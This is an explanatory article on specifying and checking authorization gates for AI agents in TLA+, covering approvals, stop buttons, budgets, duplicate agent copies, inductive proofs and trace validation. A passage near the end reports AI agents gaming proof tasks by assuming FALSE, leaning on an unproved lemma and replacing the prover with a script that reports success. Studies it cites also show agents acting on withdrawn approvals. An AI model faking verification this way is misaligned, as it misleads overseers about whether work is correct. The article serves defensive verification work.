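`live[a]` is true until somebody withdraws approval `a`, and `covers[a]` is the request that `a` approved. `seen[a]` is the version of the invoice that the reviewer saw, and `version[r]` is the current one. The rule must be an action property because an approval may properly lapse after the payment.

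All three conditions must hold for the same approval. Santos-Grueiro gives an example of what can happen otherwise. A reviewer gives approval 3 for version 7 of a ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and a reviewer gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. A program that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version finds both, because approval 3 is live and approval 4 is for version 8. Yet nobody currently approves the change to version 8. In TLA+, the mistake is to write two separate `\E a` formulas instead of one.

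Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. For example, a user approved a command that ran a script, and the product later ran a rewritten version of the script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something that the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the user never saw.

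The gate's specification cannot reveal mistakes like those twelve, because `r` stands for both the payment the reviewer saw and the payment the gate makes. To model them, an engineer would need separate variables for the payment on the reviewer's screen and the payment sent to the bank, with a rule that they match.

The check is needed even when the agent is told that its authorisation has changed. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which the owner of some data withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact partway through. Without any signal of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unauthorised effect in 25 of 36 runs, and Gemma 4 31B did so in 34. When the agent received a notice, the numbers fell to 1 and 10. A service that checked the authorisation in the same step as the write allowed no unauthorised effects, as its design guarantees.

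This is harder when one service holds the approvals and another makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a single-use reservation that expires after a set time. The reservation remains valid until then even if somebody withdraws the approval, so `NoStaleUse` would fail and the team would need a weaker rule that allows a short delay. Proofs in Lean cover both arrangements, assuming that every effect passes through the checking service. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) has a similar rule, under which a change of revision makes older permits unusable but leaves past effects unchanged.

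Agents can also act on other outdated information. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reads that a trip starts on 14 June. The user changes the date to 21 June while the agent is drafting the booking, and the agent books the old date. Khan's TLA+ model records when each operation read its data and when it wrote its result. The invariant forbids another agent from writing a different value between that read and write. A similar formula covers the case where an agent plans to use a tool but somebody removes it before the agent calls it.

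One of Khan's earlier formulas was too strict. It was meant to find operations that relied on work that was later undone, by looking for values that no surviving operation had written. But it also flagged harmless runs in which an agent read an initial value. Khan replaced it with a formula that also uses the history of which operations each operation relied on and which ones the system had undone.

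### Budgets

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for proving agents' identity and permissions, a budget is a ceiling written into a token. The protocol does not add up what an agent spends, so twenty 50-cent calls could each respect a 50-cent ceiling and cost $10 together. AIP leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

Subset rules for delegation don't prevent overspending either, because two agents can both have permission to spend the same last dollar. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) instead requires an agent's own costs plus the budgets it hands to other agents to stay within its budget. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, and uses TLC and TLAPS to check a specification of a budget that agents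 cannot copy or spend twice.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a system can follow such rules and still overspend. In its example, two agents share a budget of two payments. The table adds a ledger and a history variable, `made`, which counts the payments that really happened.

| Event | `settled` | `reserved` | `free` | `made` |
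|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B pays | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A sends a payment, and the reply gets lost | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The controller gives up on A and takes back its share | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B pays with that share | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A's payment goes through after all | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The invariant `settled + reserved + free = Budget` holds in every row, yet the agents have made three payments. The rule that matters is `made <= Budget`. The gate cannot read `made`, which depends on what happens at the bank, but the specification can include it.

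Zhu and Wang's solution keeps A's share reserved until there is reliable evidence that the payment did or did not happen. A timeout does not count as such evidence. If the answer never comes, the system writes off the share, so some of the budget may go unused. They checked the design with TLA+ on small instances, and their tests detected a deliberately broken version that gave refunds after a timeout.

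### Two live copies of one agent

An agent that runs for weeks will sometimes crash, and its operator will restore it from a backup. If the original turns out to be still running, there are two copies with the same identity and the same permissions. Saeed Farrokhi's proposal in *Review request* is that at most one copy may have authority to produce effects for a given identity and epoch, where the epoch is a number that increases with each restoration. Without the epochs, the rule is:

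```
Cardinality({c \in Copies : holds[c]}) <= 1
```

The mention of epochs weakens the rule, because an old copy from epoch 1 and a new copy from epoch 2 could both have authority without violating it. His follow-up, *World 7 v0.2* (2026), closes this gap by requiring that the expiry of a *lease* (a time-limited grant of authority) never leaves two copies with authority at once.

Even that may not be enough. Suppose the old copy freezes for a minute, its lease expires, and the new copy takes over. According to the list of leases, only one copy has authority. But the old copy wakes up and sends the payment it was working on, unaware that anything has changed. The usual defence is *fencing*, in which the receiver rejects requests from old epochs. The matching rule is about the payments that the receiver accepts:

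```
[][\A c \in Copies : accepted'[c] # accepted[c] => epoch[c] = newest]_vars
```

If a new epoch reaches the receiver only when the new copy first contacts it, TLC will find a run in which the old copy makes its payment before that contact. The system therefore has to announce the new epoch to the receiver before the new copy starts work. Farrokhi's rules are still a plan, and in late August he was asking the mailing list for help turning them into a small TLA+ specification.

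### The rules together

The table leaves out the opening "for every request", "for every agent" and so on.

| Violation | Formula | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Payment without approval | `runs[r] > 0 => r \in granted` | Allows two payments after one approval |
| Repeated payment | `runs[r] <= 1` | Allows the same invoice under two identifiers |
| Payment after refusal | `r \in refused => runs[r] = 0` | Also fails if the refusal comes after the payment |
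| Missing record | `runs[r] > 0 => r \in Logged` | Allows one entry for two payments |
| Payment after a stop | `[][stopped => runs' = runs]_vars` | Allows payments once something clears `stopped` |
| Excessive delegation | `a # b => lent[a][b] \subseteq own[a]` | Lets B keep a permission that A has lost |
| Credential outlives its session | `session[s] = "closed" => cred[s] = "revoked"` | Allows a service to accept a revoked credential |
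| Stale approval | `[][runs'[r] > runs[r] => Fresh(r)]_vars` | Covers only the facts listed in `Fresh` |
| Overspending | `made <= Budget` | Allows one agent to use up everyone's share |
| Two live copies | `Cardinality({c \in Copies : holds[c]}) <= 1` | Allows an old copy to act after its lease expires |

### Invariants that repeat the gate's own rule

An invariant that holds is good evidence only if the system being checked could have violated it. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents in hospitals and other regulated settings. The gate blocks forbidden actions, such as a dose of the cancer drug vincristine above the permitted maximum, while the model is still generating them. The safety invariant requires the gate's status to be DENY whenever an action is not valid under the current policy. TLC found no violation in 324 distinct states, with three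 possible actions and up to five versions of the policy.

Sharma describes the gate as deciding by evaluating each action against the current policy. A specification that follows this description would contain something like these two lines:

```
Decide == status' = IF Valid(action, policy) THEN "permit" ELSE "deny"
Safe   == ~Valid(action, policy) => status = "deny"
```

After the gate decides, `Safe` can fail only if the action or the policy changes. Checking `Safe` is therefore useful for finding outdated decisions, but it cannot show that `Valid` is correct. If somebody typed a maximum dose of 7.5 instead of 0.75, the gate and the invariant would both use the wrong number. Sharma acknowledges that the design depends on people stating the policy correctly.

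Sharma's five variables include the gate's verdict, but none records whether a patient received the dose. The check therefore covers only verdicts, and someone still has to show that a denied action cannot happen.

Whether an action violates the invariant also depends on which policy the invariant refers to. Sharma calculates that up to 8,194 actions could run under an outdated policy, because a new one may take up to 59 seconds to come into force. Those actions would violate an invariant that refers to the newest issued policy, but not one that refers to the policy the gate is using.

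The payment gate's rules avoid this circularity by using variables that the gate doesn't check. `Execute` checks `status` and `stopped`, while `ApprovedFirst` uses `granted` and `runs`. An engineer can confirm that the rule catches violations by deleting the line `status[r] = "approved"` from `Execute`. TLC should then report an unapproved payment after one step.

### A gate that blocks everything

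All these safety rules would still hold if an engineer deleted `Execute`, so the payment gate also needs a rule that approved payments go out. EHV has the same gap. Its only liveness property is that every policy update eventually takes effect, so a gate that denied every action would satisfy both of EHV's properties.

```
FairSpec  == Spec /\ \A r \in Req : WF_vars(Execute(r))
Completed == \A r \in Req :
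                status[r] = "approved" ~> (status[r] = "done" \/ stopped)
```

`Completed` requires the gate to eventually pay every approved request unless somebody stops the gate. `Spec` alone does not guarantee this, but adding weak fairness on `Execute(r)` does, because that action stays possible from approval until payment or a stop. `Approve` has no fairness condition because a reviewer may never answer. If reviewers could withdraw approvals, `Completed` would need to allow withdrawal as a third outcome.

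`Completed` would hold vacuously if no request ever reached the status "approved", so the engineer has to confirm that approvals do happen in the model.

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured two requirements in running systems. *Refusal safety* means that no denied effect happens after the decision, not even one that the system later reverses. *Authorization completeness* means that every approved action that is still possible and still authorised gets done. To make completeness testable, they required completion within a fixed number of turns.

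They tested three models on 100 customer-service cases, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Each model handled each case twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. In most of the seven failures, the model asked for confirmation again instead of acting. This was sometimes reasonable, for example when the model had just discovered a difference in price. An agent that always refuses would also have carried out none of the rejected actions, but it would have completed none of the approved ones.

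The frameworks that run the agents lost far more approved work. Some CrewAI workflows pause for approval while several branches run in parallel. After such a pause, CrewAI recorded the approval but did not schedule the approved step, so 336 of 672 approved actions never happened. It blocked all 672 rejected actions, so it would have passed a test that checked only rejections. After Deng and colleagues repaired the scheduling, all 672 approved actions went through. Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of two cancellations when a user approved both in one reply, but carried out both when the approvals arrived separately.

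Deng and colleagues also found failures of the opposite kind. In the framework Agno, a user approved a transfer on the condition that the account kept a certain reserve. Another payment then used part of the money, and Agno made the transfer anyway in all four such runs. `NoStaleUse` would rule this out if `Fresh` included the reserve.

They then replayed public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. They could compare an approval with a rejection in 59 workflows, and four of those carried out the protected action after a rejection. Three did not read the reviewer's answer, and the fourth took the correct branch for rejections but then wrote "Approved" into the record. All four had passed a check that an approval step was present.

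*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026), a tool that analyses workflow diagrams, offers a stricter check, which requires every path to a sensitive tool to go through a human reviewer. A workflow that asks the reviewer and ignores the answer would still pass this check. It would fail a rule such as `RefusedUnpaid`, because that rule refers to both the answer and the payment.

These figures don't show how common such failures are, because Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to cause trouble. The 672 approved actions in CrewAI also came from only 42 original proposals, which they repeated under different conditions.

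## Checking the invariants, by search and by proof

To check the payment gate, an engineer gives TLC the specification and a short configuration file that sets the gate's size and lists the rules.

```
SPECIFICATION Spec
CONSTANT Req = {r1, r2}
INVARIANTS ApprovedFirst PaidOnce RefusedUnpaid Recorded
PROPERTY NoneAfterStop
```

The second line limits the agent to two requests. TLC generates every state that this small gate can reach and tests the rules in each one. If the rules pass, they hold for every run with two requests, in every possible order, but a run with three could still break them. A proof can cover any number of requests, though it takes more work.

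### How TLC searches

TLC starts with `Init`, which it reads from left to right like a list of assignments, as Merz explains. A line such as `stopped = FALSE` gives a variable its value. A line such as `x \in 0..3` produces four initial states, one for each value. TLC can't evaluate `x \in Nat`, even if the next line limits `x` to at most 3, because there are infinitely many natural numbers. The gate's `Init` gives each variable a single value, so the gate has one initial state.

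TLC puts this state in a queue. It then repeatedly takes the state at the front, computes every state that one step of `Next` can lead to, and adds the new ones to the back. With two requests, the initial state leads to three others, because the operator can stop the gate or the agent can submit either request. Those three lead to seven more, including the state in which both requests are held. TLC reaches that state twice, because the agent can submit the requests in either order, and ignores it the second time. The search ends when the queue is empty.

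TLC keeps a *fingerprint* of each state, a 64-bit number calculated from the values of the variables, so that it can recognise old states without storing them in full. If two different states had the same fingerprint, TLC would skip the second, along with any states reachable only through it. The tutorial *Model-Checking Safety Properties* warns that such a collision would make the result unreliable. The chance of even one collision is about 1 in 100,000 with 20 million states and about 1 in 230 with 400 million. TLC prints an estimate of this risk when it finishes.

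Because of the queue, TLC examines all the states one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on. This is called breadth-first search, and it ensures that the first violation TLC finds is one that takes the fewest steps to reach. TLC also records which state each new state came from. When a rule fails, it follows these links back to the start and prints the path from there to the violation. For liveness properties, it also keeps all the steps between states and looks for a loop in which the required event never happens.

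### How many states there are

Each request has one of five statuses, and the gate is either stopped or not. The values of `runs`, `granted` and `refused` follow from the statuses. For example, `runs[r]` is 1 if `r` is done and 0 otherwise. So without the log, a gate with n requests has 2 × 5ⁿ states. The log adds more states, because paying r1 and then r2 leaves a different list from paying r2 and then r1.

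| Requests | States without the log | States with the log | With the log and symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 52 | 30 |
| 5 | 6,250 | 10,288 | 252 |
| 10 | 19,531,250 | 395,126,272 | 2,002 |

With ten requests, including the log makes the check 20 times as large, even though no step of the gate reads the log. To check `PaidOnce` on a bigger gate, an engineer should leave the log out and check `Recorded` separately on a smaller gate.

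The last column shows the effect of *symmetry*. The gate treats r1 and r2 alike, so checking the state in which r1 is held and r2 is idle also covers the reverse. If the engineer declares the requests interchangeable, TLC explores only one state from each group that differs only in which request has which status. The explored states then differ only in how many requests have each status. The reduction takes computing time, because TLC has to compare each state with its renamed versions, and there are 3,628,800 ways to rename ten requests. In practice, symmetry is most useful for sets of about three to five elements.

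The declaration also has to be true. If the gate always paid r1 before r2, the two would not be interchangeable, and TLC could skip the state that contained the violation. Symmetry reduction can also give wrong results for liveness properties, so engineers usually turn it off when checking them.

A *state constraint* limits the search directly. With the constraint `Len(log) <= 3`, TLC does not continue from any state with more than three payments in the log. Some specifications need a constraint because they have infinitely many states, for example because they include a clock that never stops. The drawback is that TLC does not check the rest of a run after the constraint is violated.

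For specifications that are too large even with these measures, TLC can *simulate*, following random runs and checking the rules along the way. It can continue for as long as the engineer likes, but it has no way to detect when it has checked every possible run. In the split version of the gate, a payment that has begun still goes out after a stop. With one request and every possible step equally likely, about one random run in 24 shows this flaw. Random runs are much less likely to hit longer sequences. The shortest run that exposed the data-loss bug in Amazon's DynamoDB had 35 steps. If only one such run existed and each step had one alternative, a random run would find it about once in 34 billion attempts.

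### Reading a counterexample

When TLC checks `NoneAfterStop` on the split gate, it prints the six states below, shown for one request and without the history variables.

| Step | `status` | `runs` | `stopped` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | idle | 0 | FALSE |
| `Submit` | held | 0 | FALSE |
| `Approve` | approved | 0 | FALSE |
| `Begin` | running | 0 | FALSE |
| `Stop` | running | 0 | TRUE |
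| `Finish` | done | 1 | TRUE |

The last step breaks the rule because the gate was already stopped when `runs` went from 0 to 1, though each state is allowed on its own. No shorter run breaks the rule, so every step is needed for the failure, and the engineer can look for one that the design could have prevented. The agent, the reviewer and the operator can act whenever they like, so the engineer is left with `Begin` and `Finish`, which belong to the gate, and with when the gate lets a stop take effect.

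The quickest repair is to add `~stopped` to `Finish`. TLC then finds no violation, but only because `Finish` checks for the stop and makes the payment in a single step. In a program these would again be two steps, so the flaw remains, but the specification no longer shows it.

A lock that makes a stop wait for any payment in progress does close the gap. In the specification, the lock is an extra condition on `Stop`.

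```
Stop ==
  /\ \A r \in Req : status[r] # "running"
  /\ stopped' = TRUE
  /\ UNCHANGED <<status, runs, granted, refused, log>>
```

The stop can no longer take effect while a payment is running, and no payment can start afterwards, so `NoneAfterStop` holds. But if the agent has a long list of approved requests, there may always be a payment running, and the operator could wait a very long time. A better design also splits the stop into two steps. Pressing the button immediately prevents new payments from starting, and the gate confirms the stop once the last running payment has finished. The rule then applies from the confirmation onwards.

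After each change, the engineer should run TLC again on all the rules, including those that passed before, because a repair can fail, as Amazon's first one for S3 did.

### When the gate has nothing left to do

TLC also reports any *deadlock*, a state from which no step is possible, unless the engineer turns this check off. The deadlock in Merz's queue, where every process had gone to sleep, was a real fault, but a deadlock in a gate may just mean that the work is over.

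TLC never reports a deadlock for the payment gate as written, because `Stop` remains possible after a stop, even though it no longer changes anything. If the engineer rules out these repeated stops by adding `~stopped` to `Stop`, TLC reports a deadlock after one step. The operator stops the gate before any request has arrived, and nothing more can happen, which is the correct behavior for a stopped gate.

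Turning off the deadlock check would suppress the report, but it would also hide real deadlocks. It is safer to describe the acceptable ending as a step that changes nothing.

```
Finished ==
  /\ stopped
  /\ \A r \in Req : status[r] # "held"
  /\ UNCHANGED vars
```

Once `Next` includes `Finished` as a choice, TLC accepts this ending but still reports any other state that has no next step. However, the deadlock check is a weak test for a gate with a stop button. As long as the operator can press the button, a step is possible, so TLC reports no deadlock even if the gate accepts requests and never pays them. The liveness property `Completed` catches this failure because it requires approved payments to go out.

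### Passing for the wrong reason

Merz advises people who use TLC to "be suspicious of success". A rule can hold because the design is good, or because a mistake has made the forbidden event impossible in the model.

Suppose the engineer misspells "approved" in `Execute` and writes `status[r] = "aproved"`. TLA+ has no types, so TLC doesn't flag the mistake. The comparison is always false, so the gate never pays and all the safety rules hold. One clue is that TLC finds 32 states for two requests instead of 52. Another is TLC's coverage report, which lists how many states each action produced and would show none for `Execute`.

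A constraint can also hide a violation. If an engineer checks the split gate with the constraint `~stopped`, perhaps to halve the work, TLC does not continue from any state where the gate has stopped. It therefore never takes the `Finish` step that breaks `NoneAfterStop`, so the rule passes. The coverage report looks normal because `Finish` still happens in runs without a stop.

Some invariants are true of almost any system. If the engineer writes `\E` ("for at least one") for `\A` ("for every"), `ApprovedFirst` becomes:

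```
\E r \in Req : runs[r] > 0 => r \in granted
```

An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so one unpaid request satisfies this formula, whatever the gate does with the others. Similarly, if someone leaves `Req` empty in the configuration file, every rule that begins `\A r \in Req` holds. Merz's example of the same effect is `\A x \in {} : 0 = 1`, which is true because the empty set has no members that could make it false.

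One remedy is to check an invariant that should fail. For the payment gate, the engineer can add `\A r \in Req : runs[r] = 0`, which means that the gate never pays anyone. TLC should find the counterexample `Submit`, `Approve`, `Execute`. If this invariant passes, the gate can't make payments and the other results are useless.

Another remedy is to break the gate on purpose and confirm that the right rule fails.

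| Deliberate mistake | Rule that should fail | Shortest run |
|---|---|---|
| `Execute` doesn't check for a stop | `NoneAfterStop` | `Submit`, `Approve`, `Stop`, `Execute` |
| `Execute` leaves the status at "approved" | `PaidOnce` | `Submit`, `Approve`, `Execute`, `Execute` |
| `Execute` doesn't write to the log | `Recorded` | `Submit`, `Approve`, `Execute` |
| `Approve` doesn't check for a stop | None | None |

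The first of these mistakes would expose the bad constraint, because `NoneAfterStop` would still pass. In the last row, nothing fails because `Execute` makes its own check. The team can then decide whether the check in `Approve` is unnecessary or whether to add a rule, such as one that forbids approvals after a stop.

A published example shows why such tests deserve a close look. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) describes a protocol for AI agents that share documents, modelled on how processors keep their caches consistent. Before an agent can change a document, it must get exclusive access, which invalidates the other agents' copies. The main invariant is that no two agents hold modified copies at the same time. Parakhin deliberately broke the protocol by letting agents get exclusive access without invalidating the other copies, and reports that TLC found a run in which two agents both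 write.

That run is impossible in the specification as printed. The action for writing also invalidates every other copy, so after the first agent writes, the second no longer has the access it needs. The invariant therefore holds however agents get exclusive access, and the broken protocol would pass. It would violate a stronger invariant, that at most one agent has either exclusive access or a modified copy, after two steps.

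Another of the paper's invariants is meant to limit how long an agent works from an old copy. It requires the number of times the agent has read the document, minus the version number of its copy, to be at most three. Nothing in the printed actions stops an agent from reading, so five reads of the first version break the rule. Yet Parakhin reports that TLC explored about 2,400 states and found no violation. The printed specification has infinitely many states, because the version numbers and read counts can grow without limit. TLC must therefore have checked a different model, probably one with an added constraint, and readers can't tell what the result covers without knowing the difference.

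### What a small instance can miss

Parakhin checked the invariants with only three agents, so does not claim that they hold for ten, but believes they do because the specification treats all agents alike. The paper also concedes that a fourth or fifth agent might cause new problems.

A simple mistake in the gate shows why this caution is needed. Suppose `Execute` should check that the request it is about to pay has the status "approved", but checks only that the reviewer has approved some request and that this one is still unpaid (`granted # {} /\ runs[r] = 0`). With one request, the mistaken check is equivalent to the correct one, so TLC finds no error. With two requests, the reviewer can approve r1 and the gate can pay r2. TLC finds this run in three steps.

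MongoDB's specification of its distributed transactions had a flaw of this kind. MongoDB's routers pass a customer's operations to the servers that hold the data, and the specification wrongly allowed one transaction to use two routers with different read timestamps. Cheng and colleagues report that an AI agent found the resulting violation of snapshot isolation, the rule that each transaction must read from one consistent snapshot. Model checking had missed it because the configuration contained only one router. There is no evidence that the product shares the flaw. It was one of 46 problems they found while preparing specifications for a benchmark, and 35 of the 46 have since been fixed.

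An instance should include at least two of everything that could interact, such as requests, reviewers, servers and copies of the agent. It should also be large enough to cross every limit in the design. For example, a gate that blocks the agent after three payments needs at least four requests, since with fewer it never blocks one. The number of states is a poor guide to whether an instance is big enough, because a check can cover millions of states without including a run with two routers.

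Small instances are often enough, and one request is enough to check `PaidOnce` for the payment gate. If a gate with a thousand requests pays request `r` twice in some run, we can delete every step that concerns another request and still have a possible run of a gate whose only request is `r`. This works because each step on `r` depends only on the status of `r` and on whether the gate has stopped. So if any gate of this design can break `PaidOnce`, the gate with one request can too. That gate has ten states, which TLC can search in an instant.

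This argument depends on the requests being independent of each other, so it fails for the careless gate above, in which an approval of r1 affects r2, and for any gate with a shared budget. No bound works for every design. For any number N, someone could write a gate that pays any unpaid request, approved or not, once the reviewer has approved N requests. This gate passes a check with N requests, because by then there is no unapproved request left to pay, but fails a check with N + 1.

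### A proof for any number of requests

A proof by induction avoids the problem of bounds. The engineer shows that a statement is true at the start, and that every step from a state where it is true leads to a state where it is still true. The statement is then true in every reachable state, however many requests there are. A statement that meets both conditions is called an *inductive invariant*.

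`PaidOnce`, which states that `runs[r]` is at most 1 for every request `r`, is an invariant of the gate but not an inductive one. A state in which `r` has the status "approved" and `runs[r]` is already 1 satisfies `PaidOnce`, but `Execute` can then raise `runs[r]` to 2. The gate never reaches such a state, because a request that has been through `Execute` is done and never becomes approved again. The induction can't use this fact because it assumes only `PaidOnce`, which doesn't include it.

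The solution is to prove a stronger statement that ties `runs` to `status`.

```
Stages == {"idle", "held", "approved", "rejected", "done"}
Inv ==
  /\ status \in [Req -> Stages]
  /\ runs = [r \in Req |-> IF status[r] = "done" THEN 1 ELSE 0]
```

The first line of `Inv` requires `status` to be a table that gives each request one of the five statuses. The second requires the payment count to be 1 for requests that are done and 0 for all others. `Inv` implies `PaidOnce` and rules out the troublesome state. The remaining step is to check the initial state and each action.

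- In the initial state, every request is idle and every count is 0, as `Inv` requires.
- `Submit(r)` changes the status from idle to held. The count was 0 and stays 0, which is right for a held request.
- `Approve(r)` and `Reject(r)` change the status from held to approved or rejected. The count is again 0 before and after.
- `Execute(r)` is possible only if the status is approved, so by `Inv` the count is 0. The step makes the status done and the count 1.
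- `Stop` changes neither variable, and nor do stuttering steps.

Each step leaves the status and count of every other request unchanged. The argument does not depend on the number of requests.

It also shows why a crash between sending a payment and recording it is dangerous. If the crash returns the request to "approved", the request has a count of 1. That is the state that made the first attempt fail, and from it the gate can pay twice.

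Finding the stronger statement is often the hardest part. Cheng and colleagues describe a proof about etcd, a database that keeps its data on several servers. The servers elect a leader for each numbered term, and no term may have two leaders. This rule isn't inductive either, because it doesn't mention votes. The stronger statement adds that every leader has votes from a majority of the servers and that each server votes for at most one candidate per term. Any two majorities have a server in common, so if one term had two leaders, some server would have voted for both, which the second condition forbids. A payment gate that runs on several servers would need a similar argument to show that only one of them makes payments at a time.

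### What Apalache and TLAPS add

Before writing a detailed proof, an engineer can use Apalache to test whether a statement is inductive. Apalache first checks that `Init` implies `Inv`. It then asks its constraint solver for a single step that breaks the statement, where x₀ and x₁ stand for the values of all the variables before and after the step:

Inv(x₀) ∧ Next(x₀, x₁) ∧ ¬Inv(x₁)

If the solver finds a solution, it gives the engineer a concrete state to check. For `PaidOnce`, it could be the approved request with a count of 1. The engineer then has to work out whether the gate can reach that state. If it can, the design has a bug; otherwise, the statement needs strengthening.

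The number of requests is still fixed, but it can be much larger than in an ordinary search because Apalache checks only one step and doesn't list the reachable states. Merz demonstrates this with a specification in which several computers have to detect that they have all finished their work. TLC finds 17 states for four computers and 65 for six. These numbers fit the formula 2ⁿ + 1, which gives more than 10³⁰ states for a hundred computers, far too many to list. Apalache still easily confirms that the statement is inductive for a hundred computers.

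TLAPS removes the limit on the number. The proof for the gate has this outline, where `Inv'` means that `Inv` holds after the step.

```
THEOREM Spec => []PaidOnce
<1>1. Init => Inv
<1>2. Inv /\ [Next]_vars => Inv'
<1>3. Inv => PaidOnce
<1>4. QED BY <1>1, <1>2, <1>3, PTL DEF Spec
```

`PTL` calls a prover for temporal logic, which combines the first three steps into a claim about whole runs. Each of those steps needs its own proof. To prove the second, the engineer would normally go through the actions one at a time, as in the list above, and tell TLAPS which definitions to use. When TLAPS fails to prove a step, the engineer often can't tell whether the step is false or just too hard for the prover, so Merz recommends using the model checkers to remove errors first. He also notes that proofs of liveness properties take more effort and are less automatic. A team might well prove `PaidOnce`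 for any number of requests but only check `Completed` with TLC on small instances.

### What the proof depends on

TLAPS splits a proof into many small claims and sends them to other programs, including the constraint solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle. A mistake in any of these programs could cause TLAPS to accept a false claim. The risk is small, but when Cheng and colleagues prepared MongoDB's specification, they found that TLAPS expanded one nested definition incorrectly, and they had to rewrite the definition.

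Like a pass from TLC, a proof can be empty. Cheng and colleagues asked AI agents to prove properties of existing specifications and caught some cheating. One agent added an assumption equivalent to `FALSE` to a specification of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed programs. Anything follows from `FALSE`, so the agent could "prove" that the servers always agree. Another based its proof on a lemma, a supporting claim, that it had left unproved. A third replaced the TLAPS program with a script that reported success.

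People can make the first two mistakes by accident, for example by adding a convenient assumption during a long proof and forgetting to remove it. Cheng and colleagues added a strict mode to TLAPS that treats missing proofs as errors. Running TLC on the file that contains the proof is a simple way to partly check the assumptions. TLAPS accepts every `ASSUME` line without proof, but TLC evaluates each one for the instance it is about to explore and stops if it is false. A run with two requests won't expose an assumption that is true for two requests but false for three.

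## Tying the specification to the running code

TLC checks only the payment gate's specification, so engineers need other ways to check that the program follows it. They can compare the program's logs with the specification, generate tests from the specification, replay TLC's counterexamples on the program, or run the program alongside a simple model. These methods examine particular runs, so they can find departures from the specification but can't rule out others. A proof that the code follows the specification covers every run, but it depends on assumptions about everything the code interacts with.

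### Comparing a log with the specification

*Trace validation* checks whether the log of a running program matches a behaviour the specification allows. Suppose a test of the gate produces this log.

```
1  submit   r1
2  approve  r1
3  submit   r2
4  stop
5  pay      r1
```

The engineer first maps each kind of event to an action. Here "pay" maps to `Execute`, and each of the other events maps to the action with the same name. A second specification then reads the log one line at a time.

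```
VARIABLE line

TraceInit == Init /\ line = 1
TraceNext ==
  /\ line <= Len(Trace)
  /\ line' = line + 1
  /\ LET e == Trace[line] IN
       \/ e.event = "submit"  /\ Submit(e.req)
       \/ e.event = "approve" /\ Approve(e.req)
       \/ e.event = "reject"  /\ Reject(e.req)
       \/ e.event = "pay"     /\ Execute(e.req)
       \/ e.event = "stop"    /\ Stop
```

`Trace` is the log as a list of records, and `LET` names the current record `e`. Each step has to match the next line of the log and be a step that the gate's specification allows.

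| Log line | Action | `status` of r1 and r2 afterwards | `stopped` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Submit(r1)` | held, idle | FALSE |
| 2 | `Approve(r1)` | approved, idle | FALSE |
| 3 | `Submit(r2)` | approved, held | FALSE |
| 4 | `Stop` | approved, held | TRUE |
| 5 | `Execute(r1)` | impossible, because the gate has stopped | |

To check the log, the engineer gives TLC the invariant `line <= Len(Trace)`. A violation means that TLC got past the last line, so the whole log matches. Here the invariant holds because TLC can't get past line 5.

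The fault may be in the code, the specification or the log. The program may have checked for a stop before line 4 and paid afterwards, which is the flaw in the split version of the gate. But if the team has decided that a payment already in progress may finish, the program is right and the specification is too strict. The split specification, with `Begin` and `Finish`, would allow this log as long as TLC may add a `Begin` that the program didn't record. If the program writes "stop" when the operator presses the button, the gate may not have received the command until after the payment. The same five lines could appear in all three cases, so somebody has to read the code.

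### What the log leaves out

Programs rarely log everything that a specification describes. Suppose the reviewer uses a separate program that keeps no log. The engineer then has to let TLC insert approvals between the lines:

```
Unlogged == line' = line /\ \E r \in Req : Approve(r)
```

If a log has only two lines, "submit r1" and "pay r1", TLC inserts an approval between them and accepts the log, even if the gate paid without one. Trace validation checks only whether some permitted run fits the log, so a gap in the log can hide the violation that the gate exists to prevent. The log therefore needs to include every event that appears in the important rules, preferably recorded by whoever was responsible for it. For the gate, that means taking approvals from the reviewer's program and payments from the bank's statement. The bank's statement would also show any payment that bypassed the gate,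 which the gate's own log can't contain.

When events happen on different machines, the combined log can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose a reviewer approves a payment at 10:00:05 and the gate pays it at 10:00:06. If the clock on the reviewer's machine is three seconds fast, the log puts the approval after the payment, and TLC reports a violation that never happened. A slow clock can hide a real violation by making a late approval appear to come before the payment.

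One remedy is to run all the programs in a test under a single clock. Another is a *logical clock*, a counter that each program sends with its messages. A program that receives a message moves its own counter past the number in the message, so an event that could have influenced another always has the lower number. Logical clocks work across machines, but each message needs an extra field.

### Microsoft's ledger

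The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is Microsoft's software for applications that several parties share without having to trust the machines' operators. Several servers keep copies of a transaction log and elect a leader that adds to it, using a modified version of the widely used Raft protocol. Nobody had proved the modified version correct. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) describe how they tied CCF's 63,000 lines of C++ to a TLA+ specification. Rewriting the code wasn't an option, because the project was seven years old and its developers merged an average of 16 sets of changes a week.

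The team already had a test program that ran the servers' steps in a fixed order and could delay, reorder or lose messages. It also replaced the servers' clocks with a single one. The team added 15 log statements and made the changes to the test program in about a day. Getting most of the logs to match the specification took about two engineer-months over four months. Much of that time went into adding features to TLC and working out whether a mismatch came from the code or the specification.

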